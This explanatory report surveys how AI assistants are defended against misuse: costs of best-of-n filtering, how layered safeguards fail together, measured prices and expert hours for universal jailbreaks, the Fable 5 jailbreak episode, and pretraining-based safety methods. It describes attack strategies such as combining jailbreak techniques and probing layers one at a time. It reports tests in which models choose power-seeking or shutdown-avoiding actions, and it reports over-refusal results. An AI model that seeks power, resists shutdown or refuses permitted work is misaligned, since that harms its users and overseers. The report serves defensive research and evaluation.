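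Kalayci and colleagues treat the decision of when to stop generating answers as a version of Pandora's box, a problem in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep only the best one. If the distribution of prizes is known, the optimal rule is to stop at the first prize that reaches a threshold τ, at which the expected gain from one more box equals its cost. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each answer costs 0.005. The expected gain above τ is (1 − τ)²/2, so τ is 0.9 and the system needs ten answers on average. It may stop after one on an easy prompt. In practice, the distribution of scores is unknown, so they estimate it from the answers so far and allow for the uncertainty.

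They tested this on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. The method matched the quality of best-of-n while generating 15% to 35% fewer answers, and the reduction was largest when the quality target was strictest. Rho and Lee's system was 22% faster on average than generating all 32 candidates when they set it to stop at the first batch with an acceptable answer.

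*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) introduced a method that saves computation by scoring candidates while the model is still writing them and abandoning the weak ones. Pu and colleagues object that this throws away answers that begin well and go wrong later. Their method keeps the good opening and rewrites only the ending. They prove that, if rewriting succeeds often enough, it needs 22% to 26% fewer samples to find an acceptable answer than rejecting whole answers. Because both methods judge unfinished text, they face the same difficulty in safety uses as a filter that checks each token.

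The largest reduction in candidates comes from choosing more often. In blockwise best-of-n, the model writes several versions of the next short passage, the system keeps the best, and the model continues from there. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally balances reward and divergence about as well as ordinary best-of-n, with a tenth as many candidates.

Pu and colleagues tested a system with such savings on competition mathematics. With 10 candidates, it used about 2,200 output tokens per problem and solved 54.4% of them. With 100 candidates, it used about 21,800 tokens and solved 64.0%. The larger run took only four times as long, because the model can write candidates in parallel, but scoring took up nearly half of its 30 seconds. Counting only the tokens the model writes therefore underestimates how much computation the method needs. Users also have to wait for the whole process,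 since the system can't show them an answer before it has chosen one.

None of these experiments measured how often harmful answers got through, but the savings could be much larger for a safety check. With the scorer from the jailbreak example, sampling until a candidate passes takes an average of 1.06 samples on an ordinary request. If one request in a thousand is a jailbreak that takes 52 samples, the overall average is 1.11. Generating a second answer only after rejecting the first therefore avoids most of the waste that LeCun describes. With no limit on samples, however, half of the answers to the jailbroken requests would still be harmful.

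### Training a model to imitate the winner

A developer can also do the selection once, during training. The system generates n answers to each training prompt and keeps the best. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these answers so that it writes similar ones at the first attempt. Meta did this with Llama 2, and Beirami and colleagues cite four later methods, published in 2024 and 2025, for distilling best-of-n into a model.

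If a distilled model imitated best-of-16 perfectly, it would cut the computation needed for generation by 94%, because it would generate one answer per request instead of sixteen. It would also need no scorer when it answers. Generating sixteen answers to each of a million training prompts takes as much computation as the distilled model would save over 1.07 million requests, not counting scoring and fine-tuning. A popular assistant would receive that many requests quickly. Real distillation is imperfect, so these figures are a theoretical upper limit on the savings.

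Best-of-n scores candidate answers to the user's actual request, however unusual it is, and distillation removes this check. The distilled model has learned only from winning answers to its training prompts, so it has the usual weaknesses of a fine-tuned model. Distillation is a good way to improve everyday quality with little compute, but a developer who relies on selection as a separate layer of safety needs to keep a scorer running.

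Falling inference prices further weaken LeCun's objection. If the price of an answer fell tenfold, sixteen answers would cost only 1.6 times as much as one did before. But they would still cost sixteen times as much as one at the new price, and the developer could spend the difference on a larger model or a better filter. LeCun is therefore right about the cost of generating a large fixed number of answers, but much less so about the cost of a system that stops early. Lower prices don't make the scorer more accurate, and they help attackers, who can send a request repeatedly and keep whichever answer suits them.

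## How much it costs to break the layers together

To get harmful help from a commercial assistant, an attacker usually has to beat the model's refusals and its filters in the same conversation. The UK AI Security Institute managed this on every system in its 2025 report, so how much effort a break takes is more informative than whether one is possible. Laboratories that certify safes also rate them by how long they resist attack. A TL-30 rating means that testers with tools failed to open the door in 30 minutes of work.

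The effort needed to break the layers together also determines which attackers a system is likely to stop, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it. Davies, whose team at the institute records how long its experts take, calls time a "pretty rough metric". Others count dollars or attempts.

### When failure rates multiply

Suppose a model's refusals, its input filter and its output filter each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the three rates and conclude that one attack in 1,000 gets through. The correct formula is

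P(all three fail) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A and B)

where A, B and C are the failures of the three layers. Multiplying the separate rates gives the same result only if the failures are independent, so that an attack that beats one layer is no more likely than any other to beat the next. If the same 10% of attacks beat all three layers, the second and third add nothing.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates can badly underestimate how many attacks get through, even when only a few attackers are skilled. Suppose a system has three layers. Nine tenths of attacks are crude and beat each layer 1% of the time, while the other tenth are skilled and beat each layer 91% of the time. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, so multiplication gives a rate of 0.1% for all three. The actual rate is 7.5%, which is 75 times higher, because nearly every attack that beats one layer is a skilled one and will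 probably beat the others. A developer therefore has to test the whole system, since testing each layer separately can't reveal this overlap.

One attack can defeat several layers because the layers share weaknesses. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, point out that disguising a request can put it in a form that the model's safety training hardly covered and also help it past a separate filter. Layers built by the same company may also have learned from similar examples. Attackers can also combine techniques, using one against the model and another against the filter.

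Having several layers also helps less if an attacker can work on them one at a time. Suppose one technique in 100 beats any given layer, and each layer needs a different technique. An attacker who tries random combinations against three layers needs about a million attempts on average, but one who can tell which layer blocked each attempt needs only about 300, because the attempts needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying. This assumes that the techniques still work when combined, which they often don't. Fable 5 shows a notice when a weaker model has answered, which is fair to customers but also lets an attacker know that the classifier intervened.

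Layers that examine different things should share fewer weaknesses. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activations as well as its text, because the reasoning can reveal that the model is complying even when the visible answer is encoded. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for combining controls on the training data, the model and the deployed system, because each fails in its own way. Neither paper measures how much the failures overlap in a commercial system.

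### Expert hours

Davies's December 2025 talk gives two other comparisons of how long the institute's specialists took to find a universal jailbreak, besides the rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Developer (recent models) | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
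| Subject (same model) | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |

The differences between developers and between subjects are nearly as striking as the improvement over time. A company can truthfully report that its model resists biological misuse for hours while people online post other harmful answers they got in minutes. Davies thinks this is why outsiders find the state of jailbreaking so hard to follow. The UK AI Security Institute explains that some safeguards cover only one kind of misuse, and that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to restrict without inconveniencing honest users.

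These times come from one very experienced team attacking a few systems. The institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. But once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it, so the time needed to find it matters only until it leaks or the developer fixes it.

The UK AI Security Institute has not listed any newer figures on its blog for how long experts take to find a jailbreak, but in February 2026 it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, expert hours will become a less useful measure of how hard the defences are to break.

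### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures the cost in money. In July 2026 it tested whether four flagship models would help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or cyber attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced team member put together by hand.

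The researchers used 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains. Half were technical requests that are dangerous in themselves, and the other half made the harmful purpose obvious. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight goals per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and they ran it on all 72 only if it again worked on at least half. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the goals in at least one domain.

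| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The other two models withstood every combination, so expertise made no difference to the count. Their previous versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every combination, so their developers had reached this level before July. Grok 4.5 fixed the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in version 4.3, but it had about as many jailbreaks as before, or more, in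 every other domain.

#### What the prices mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who tests combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one. They multiply the price of an attempt by the number of combinations tried and the number of attempts made on each, then adjust for near-duplicate jailbreaks. By this method, a universal jailbreak costs from $102 in chemistry to $206 in cyber for Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

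Those ranges exclude biology because random search found no universal jailbreak in that domain for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to suggest that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The announcement also puts the cost in cyber at only $24. Prices vary a good deal with the method, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

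The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If a share p of all combinations work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. So after 1,000 failures, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 combinations in 1,000 work, and that a random search would need at least 333 attempts on average to find one. It then converts that number of attempts into dollars. A lucky attacker could still succeed on the first attempt. The bound is $14,200 for Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Grok 4.5 on biology because it reflects the size of the search, so it can't be used to rank them.

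A better search could cost much less. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, although Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said explicitly that its test was not the hardest possible. Seven hours of a specialist's time at $200 an hour costs $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. The institute spent its seven hours on an earlier model, so this isn't a price for Fable 5, but it shows that the cost of a random search is a poor guide to what an expert would pay.

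The prices are too low in other ways. They cover only the fees for using the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and leave out the attacker's time and the risk that the company notices thousands of suspicious requests and closes the account. FAR.AI also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some of these jailbreaks may have produced instructions that don't work.

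On 600 answers that people also labelled, the automated judge missed 24% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of the failed ones. If it missed successes at that rate everywhere, a combination would have to work on about 98% of the goals to score 75%. These misses could have hidden some strong attacks, but they probably don't explain the zeros, because human reviewers found no successful attacks in their final review of 200 answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

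#### Since July

In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked models in a similar order on its own index, with Fable 5 entering at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Grok 4.7 ranks third on a later version, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 uses different tests, so FAR.AI's jailbreaks might still work on Grok 4.7, but the result suggests a developer can improve a weak model considerably within months. FAR.AI says it will add new models as they come out, but its published prices are still for the models of July 2026.

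### Fable 5, from release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company had warned months earlier that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in critical software, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Fable 5 was the same model as the new Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 went only to trusted organisations. The safeguards were therefore the main barrier between the public and abilities that Anthropic considered dangerous.

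At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In a statement that day, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic added that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

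The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* recounts the negotiations that followed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, once Anthropic had a system to detect and block the kind of jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations.

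#### How much did the jailbreak give away?

Nobody disputes that this jailbreak got past the safeguards, but Anthropic and the government disagree about how much it mattered. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models. The government evidently thought the risk serious enough to justify an order that Bloomberg called unprecedented.

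Anthropic's best evidence is that much weaker models could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit, which is a good reason to think the demonstration itself was harmless. But it doesn't show what a jailbroken Fable 5 could have done on a harder target, where weaker models would fail. Settling that would require giving the same difficult tasks to Mythos 5, an ordinary public model and the jailbroken Fable 5, then comparing the results. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, and the government's letter contained no technical claim that anyone could check.

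An agreed severity scale would have made the argument easier to resolve, and Anthropic called for one when Fable 5 returned. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. It is modelled on CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. On this scale, a jailbreak that completely defeats a safeguard can still have low severity if it adds little capability.

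FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic added the new classifier, so the results apply to the repaired system. The June jailbreak might not have counted in the test anyway, because a narrow jailbreak is unlikely to work on three quarters of a domain's requests. A model with no known universal jailbreak can therefore still have a gap that leads a government to intervene.

Fable 5's resistance also makes it less useful to honest users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but 55.56% when those refusals counted as wrong answers. The difference on Vals AI's overall index was only 0.22 percentage points, so the refusals mostly affect people who work in the sensitive subjects.

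### An engineering problem or a weakest link

FAR.AI sees the weaknesses it found as mainly an engineering problem. Each belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against effectively. FAR.AI concludes in its announcement that security today "is a choice, not a limit of technology". Timm and colleagues attribute the resistance of the two strongest systems to more than a year of work on layered defences. This agrees with the institute's finding that resistance depends much more on investment than on how capable the model is.

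Otherwise, it would be hard to explain why four companies with comparable models got such different results. But the claim that some developers have largely solved the problem holds only for the cheap, non-adaptive kind of attack that FAR.AI tested. Davies says that attackers have responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated methods, and he expects this to continue. He thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

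The opposing argument is that even a perfect safeguard on one model achieves little if attackers can get help from another. An attacker who can use any model will choose the one that costs the least to break. At July's prices that is Grok 4.5, at $58, and making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not change that. FAR.AI, which subtitled its announcement "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", also accepts this argument.

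Some models are weaker than any of the four. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked without changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also open-weight, so its developer can't patch the copies people already have.

However, the model with the weakest safeguards determines the risk only if it is capable enough for the task. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the open models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 perform about as well in cybersecurity as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

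The two views are therefore compatible. Good engineering can protect a new ability for as long as weaker competitors lack it, which in cybersecurity now seems to be less than a year. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Once a poorly defended model catches up, further work on the best-defended one reduces the overall risk much less.

FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for every frontier model, which governments could enforce by refusing to buy models that fall short. This would raise the cost of breaking the least protected commercial services, where a company can add filters and fix known jailbreaks, but it would do little about open-weight models.

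## Putting safety into pretraining

Filters and refusals offer little protection once a developer has released a model's weights, but the developer also chooses the text that the model learns from in pretraining. Researchers have tried to make models safer by changing that text in four ways: removing dangerous documents, rewriting or annotating harmful ones, labelling text as good or bad so that the developer can later request the good kind, and adding text in which AI systems behave well. Removing documents can leave a model ignorant of a subject. The other three methods try to change how the model behaves, and the evidence for them is quite different.

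### Labelling good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, started this line of work by asking whether a model could learn from bad text without learning to imitate it. Their most successful method was conditional training. An automatic scorer R rates every sentence xⁱ in a document. The developer then puts a control token cⁱ in front of the sentence, which is "good" if R(xⁱ) is at or above a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The model trains on the labelled document, maximising

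log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

where n is the number of sentences. This is still next-token prediction, on text with some extra tokens. When the model is in use, the developer starts its text with the "good" token.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a perfectly trained model would then write the sentence x:

p(x | good) = p(x) · P(good | x) / P(good)

Since the label depends only on the score, P(good | x) is one above the threshold and zero below it. If 5% of the likely next sentences are bad, the model never writes them when conditioned on "good", and each of the others becomes about 5% more likely. In theory, this is a stronger result than RLHF can give, because the RLHF formula leaves every answer possible. But real training only approximates it, and any sentence that the scorer wrongly approves is at least as likely as before. The model can also still produce the bad sentences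 when given the other token.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid toxic text, avoid revealing personal information, and follow Python's style guide. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the models' text from 1.41% to 0.11%. The same scorer measured toxicity and supplied the training labels, so these figures can't show the scorer's own mistakes.

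Discarding low-scoring documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. Another method multiplied each sentence's training weight by e^(R/β), the factor in the RLHF formula. It reduced bad text only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable.

To compare pretraining with fine-tuning, Korbak and colleagues trained other models in the ordinary way on the first 50% or 90% of the data and used the labels only for the rest. The model trained with labels throughout produced 1.3 pieces of personal information per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for the model given labels only in the second half and 2.3 for the one given them only in the last tenth. When another model searched automatically for prompts that would extract personal information, the model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds to leak as much as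 the fine-tuned model did after one.

This comparison favored fine-tuning, which in practice often gets less than 2% of the training budget. But a model with labels from the start is also trained on two to ten times as many of them, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of early labels from the benefit of more labels. The researchers left out reinforcement learning because their attempts at it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The automated search was still finding weaknesses with every method after ten rounds.

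### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest method on much larger models. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on the parts of biology most relevant to weapons.

Their filter has two stages. A keyword search passes every document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which is more than 90% of them. A small classifier then scores the rest and removes those it rates as dangerous. The classifier needs 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document that the keyword search flags, which is 8.4% of the main pretraining text.

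On multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, an unfiltered model scored 43.6% and a filtered one 33.9%; guessing would score 25%. When the models evaluated each answer separately, without the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On a broad knowledge test, filtering lowered the score only slightly, from 45.7% to 44.7%.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best post-hoc safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text left them still ignorant of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects.

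The comparison was fair in an important respect, because O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking for its strong record against tampering, rather than ordinary refusal training, which would have been easier to beat. But they didn't train their models to follow instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary post-training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* adds a little evidence by reporting that one of these models' scores on the biology test rose only from 24.6% to 25.2% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

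Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle in itself. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data is harder to obtain. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, though an attacker wouldn't need the test questions and might pay much less. Even so, teaching a model a technical subject takes much more work than removing its refusals.

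#### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the user pastes it in or a search tool finds it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking largely prevented models from using the passages, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together than either does alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

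They reply that if a tool can find the information, the attacker could have found it without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a capable model can explain a paper that a novice would not understand. They also see an advantage for companies that host their own models. A company could train a model without the dangerous material, release it to the public, and connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

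### Why filtering works for knowledge but not for behaviour

Filtering out harmful text more broadly has given much worse results. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on the safest documents, it was easier to attack than one trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues retested a filtered model from the same project and found it only slightly more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and substantially more vulnerable to one kind of prompt-based attack.

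O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the developer is trying to prevent. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Being rude or trying to help with a harmful request takes no particular knowledge, and a model can learn the general habit of complying from almost any text. It may even need examples of bad behaviour to recognise it. This hypothesis accounts for both sets of results, but the evidence on behaviour comes from models with 1.7 billion parameters.

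Even knowledge can survive filtering if the model can work it out from the remaining text. *Beyond Safe Data* shows this with invented compounds and effects. A user may ask what a compound does, including whether it is dangerous, but must not learn which compound would cause a given injury. The researchers removed every statement that gave this forbidden information from a small model's training text, but the model could still infer it by reversing the permitted statements. It answered 30.6% of the forbidden questions when an attacker supplied the opening of the answer, and 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning.

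Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. This is the strongest evidence that filtering can remove useful knowledge. A real pharmacist needs to know which drugs are dangerous together, and the same facts would help a poisoner. O'Brien and colleagues avoided most of this loss because their subject was narrow. A better classifier would not help in a field where the same facts have both harmful and harmless uses.

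### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues kept most of the harmful material but rewrote it. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 using a language model and a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples. They turned documents that scored 1 to 3 into explanations that put the harmful content in context, such as a parent telling a child about the history behind a photograph of a lynching. They turned the most harmful documents into conversations in which someone refuses a request, and then into educational articles about why the request was wrong. The rewritten explanations alone came to 100 billion tokens.

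They also inserted a special tag at random points in harmful text. A model trained this way can estimate at any point how likely the tag is to come next. Their decoding method, SafeBeam, keeps several possible continuations and at each step discards the half for which the tag is most likely.

The headline result is that safety pretraining cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. Those figures are for models that had undergone safety post-training and then harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. Directly after safety post-training, every model's rate was near zero. Before any post-training, the rate was 44% for the ordinary base model and 11% for the safer one. Maini and colleagues also added their changes one at a time.

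| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning | Average score on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten explanations | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus harm tags | about 8% | not given |

When the researchers added the tags only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, so the tags apparently have to be there from the start to help much.

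All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and nearly the same post-training, which included a standard set of safety examples. The comparison is therefore a fair test of adding safety pretraining to common practice, but it doesn't test safety pretraining against the best post-hoc methods. The baseline had neither the recovery training nor the constraint on early tokens that Qi and colleagues had designed to make safety training last.

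Other researchers have since tested the released model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* confirms that it withstands harmless fine-tuning. After it was fine-tuned on mathematics problems, attacks on it succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, compared with 14.2% for a standard model with the same safety post-training. But *Beyond Safe Data* found that deliberately fine-tuning the model on harmful examples raised the attack success rate above 75%, and above 60% even with SafeBeam.

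Tests disagree about how much safety pretraining reduces a model's usefulness. Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on a set of alarming but harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* reports severe over-refusal, and the model followed instructions correctly 13.1% of the time, against 27.4% for an ordinary baseline. *Can Native Safety Travel?* also reports a large drop in general ability, from an average of 48.0% to 27.4%, but most of this apparent loss comes from the choice of baseline. The paper compares the safer model with the public release of SmolLM2, which is much stronger than the baseline Maini and colleagues trained themselves. On the broad knowledge test, the public SmolLM2 scored 49.6%, their own baseline 27.4% and the safer model 26.6%.

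### Teaching a model to check its own text

*Beyond Safe Data* argues that safe training text isn't enough, and that a model should also practise judging what it has just written. Its method splits pretraining documents into passages of about 100 words. After each passage, a small classifier adds a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", with the type of harm. The end-of-text token follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. The answers used in post-training get the same kind of verdict. In the invented world of compounds, the method cut the two rates of forbidden answers to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on permitted questions.

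For the main experiment, the researchers pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. They tested the verdicts in each stage separately, which few studies of safety pretraining do. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered when the attacker wrote the start of the answer.

| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
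| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Verdicts in pretraining did not help against this attack unless post-training also included them. Most of the improvement came from post-training, and adding verdicts to pretraining more than halved the attack's remaining success rate. The model trained with verdicts in both stages also recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the model with them only in post-training, though slightly more of its alarms were false. Its general abilities stayed close to the baseline's.

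The attack success rate was zero after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after hostile fine-tuning. These results depend on a company running the training, mixing about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data and making every answer begin with a verdict. Without either protection, the rates were 20.8% and 79.5% respectively. The standard model and Maini and colleagues' model got the extra examples but not the forced verdict, so the comparison favours the new method. The researchers say the method fails when outsiders control the training, as they can with an open-weight model.

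### Adding stories of well-behaved AI

A base model learns what an AI system is like from what people have written about AI, and much of that is science fiction or warnings about disaster. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether such text makes models behave worse by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters whose pretraining data differed only in the text about AI. Each model responded to thousands of short scenarios in which an AI assistant has to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, protect it from shutdown or serve some other goal of its own.

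| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, subjects covered by the added text | Misaligned choices, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% does not show a strong inclination to misbehave, and the rise to 51% means little. The fall to 9% is large, and it carried over to subjects that the added text did not cover. As in the other studies, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

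All four models then went through the same post-training, which was supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on the positive text did so 9% of the time. The advantage therefore persisted through post-training, and the researchers report that it also persisted through harmless fine-tuning. However, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, when it should have ended up worse if such text simply taught models to misbehave. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily when the model has a clear representation of it.

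*Alignment Pretraining* also acknowledges that its comparison with post-training was uneven. The added documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with toxic text and misuse. Fine-tuning aimed at the same behaviour can do much better, as Kutasov and colleagues found using examples of ethical advice. OpenAI saw the effects of a similar method fade after reinforcement learning, which *Alignment Pretraining* did not include. The positive text also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training spreads to unrelated subjects. The models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is far easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools.

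### Passing pretrained safety to another model

Few developers would pretrain a large model again just to make it safer. *Can Native Safety Travel?* reports a cheaper possibility, which is to pretrain one small safe model and use it to teach others. The teacher was Maini and colleagues' base model. The student writes its own continuation of a prompt from the safety pretraining data. At every token, training moves the student's distribution p towards the teacher's distribution q by reducing

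KL(p ‖ q)

added up over the continuation. This counts for 70% of the training objective. The rest is ordinary instruction tuning, which preserves the student's abilities. For students that divide text into different tokens, the researchers first match up the stretches of text that the tokens cover.

| Student | Attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning, ordinary safety post-training | The same, with the safety-pretrained teacher |
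|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 18.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 16.7% | 11.9% |

The smallest student did not improve when the teacher had only ordinary safety post-training (15.8%) or when it learned from the teacher's text instead of its own (15.5%). These controls rule out the possibility that any extra training on safety prompts would have helped. General ability did not fall much in any of the three students, and it rose in the largest.

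The benefit disappears when someone deliberately retrains the smallest student on enough harmful examples. On a different set of harmful requests, this student gave unsafe answers 21.4% of the time after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 38.4% for the model with ordinary post-training. When a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the rates rose to 51.0% and 57.4%, and from a fifth upwards there was no real difference. The teacher remained much safer, giving unsafe answers 23.2% of the time when a fifth of the examples were harmful and 40.8% when two fifths were.

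A student model also inherited the lack of knowledge of one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Its score on the biology test went from 31.3% to 32.0% after harmless fine-tuning. The same student model, when treated with a post-hoc method for removing knowledge, went from 28.1% to 36.3%. The post-hoc version kept more general ability, with an average score of 56.9%, compared with 51.4% for the filtered model's student.

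These results support safety pretraining because the students' safety came from a model with safe pretraining. They also weaken the case for it, because the students acquired that safety after their own pretraining had finished, which makes the method post-hoc by the usual definition. Safety training can evidently become more durable without starting at the beginning of pretraining. Its durability seems to depend on how much it changes the model's predictions in the middle of a harmful text, which ordinary refusal training barely affects.

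### Retraining costs and model size

A developer can retrain a filter within weeks of a new jailbreak, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but a mistake in the pretraining data stays in the model. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s to train, and frontier models take far more. The researchers report that adding text about well-behaved AI late in training can provide most of the benefit. They trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them from such text. After post-training, and without the instruction to behave well, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen ten times as much of this text throughout pretraining. The added text lowered average ability by 2 to 4 percentage points in either case.

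Intervening late in training works better for shaping a model's behaviour than for limiting its knowledge. A developer can add good examples to a finished model, but to keep it ignorant of a subject, the developer has to exclude documents about it from the start.

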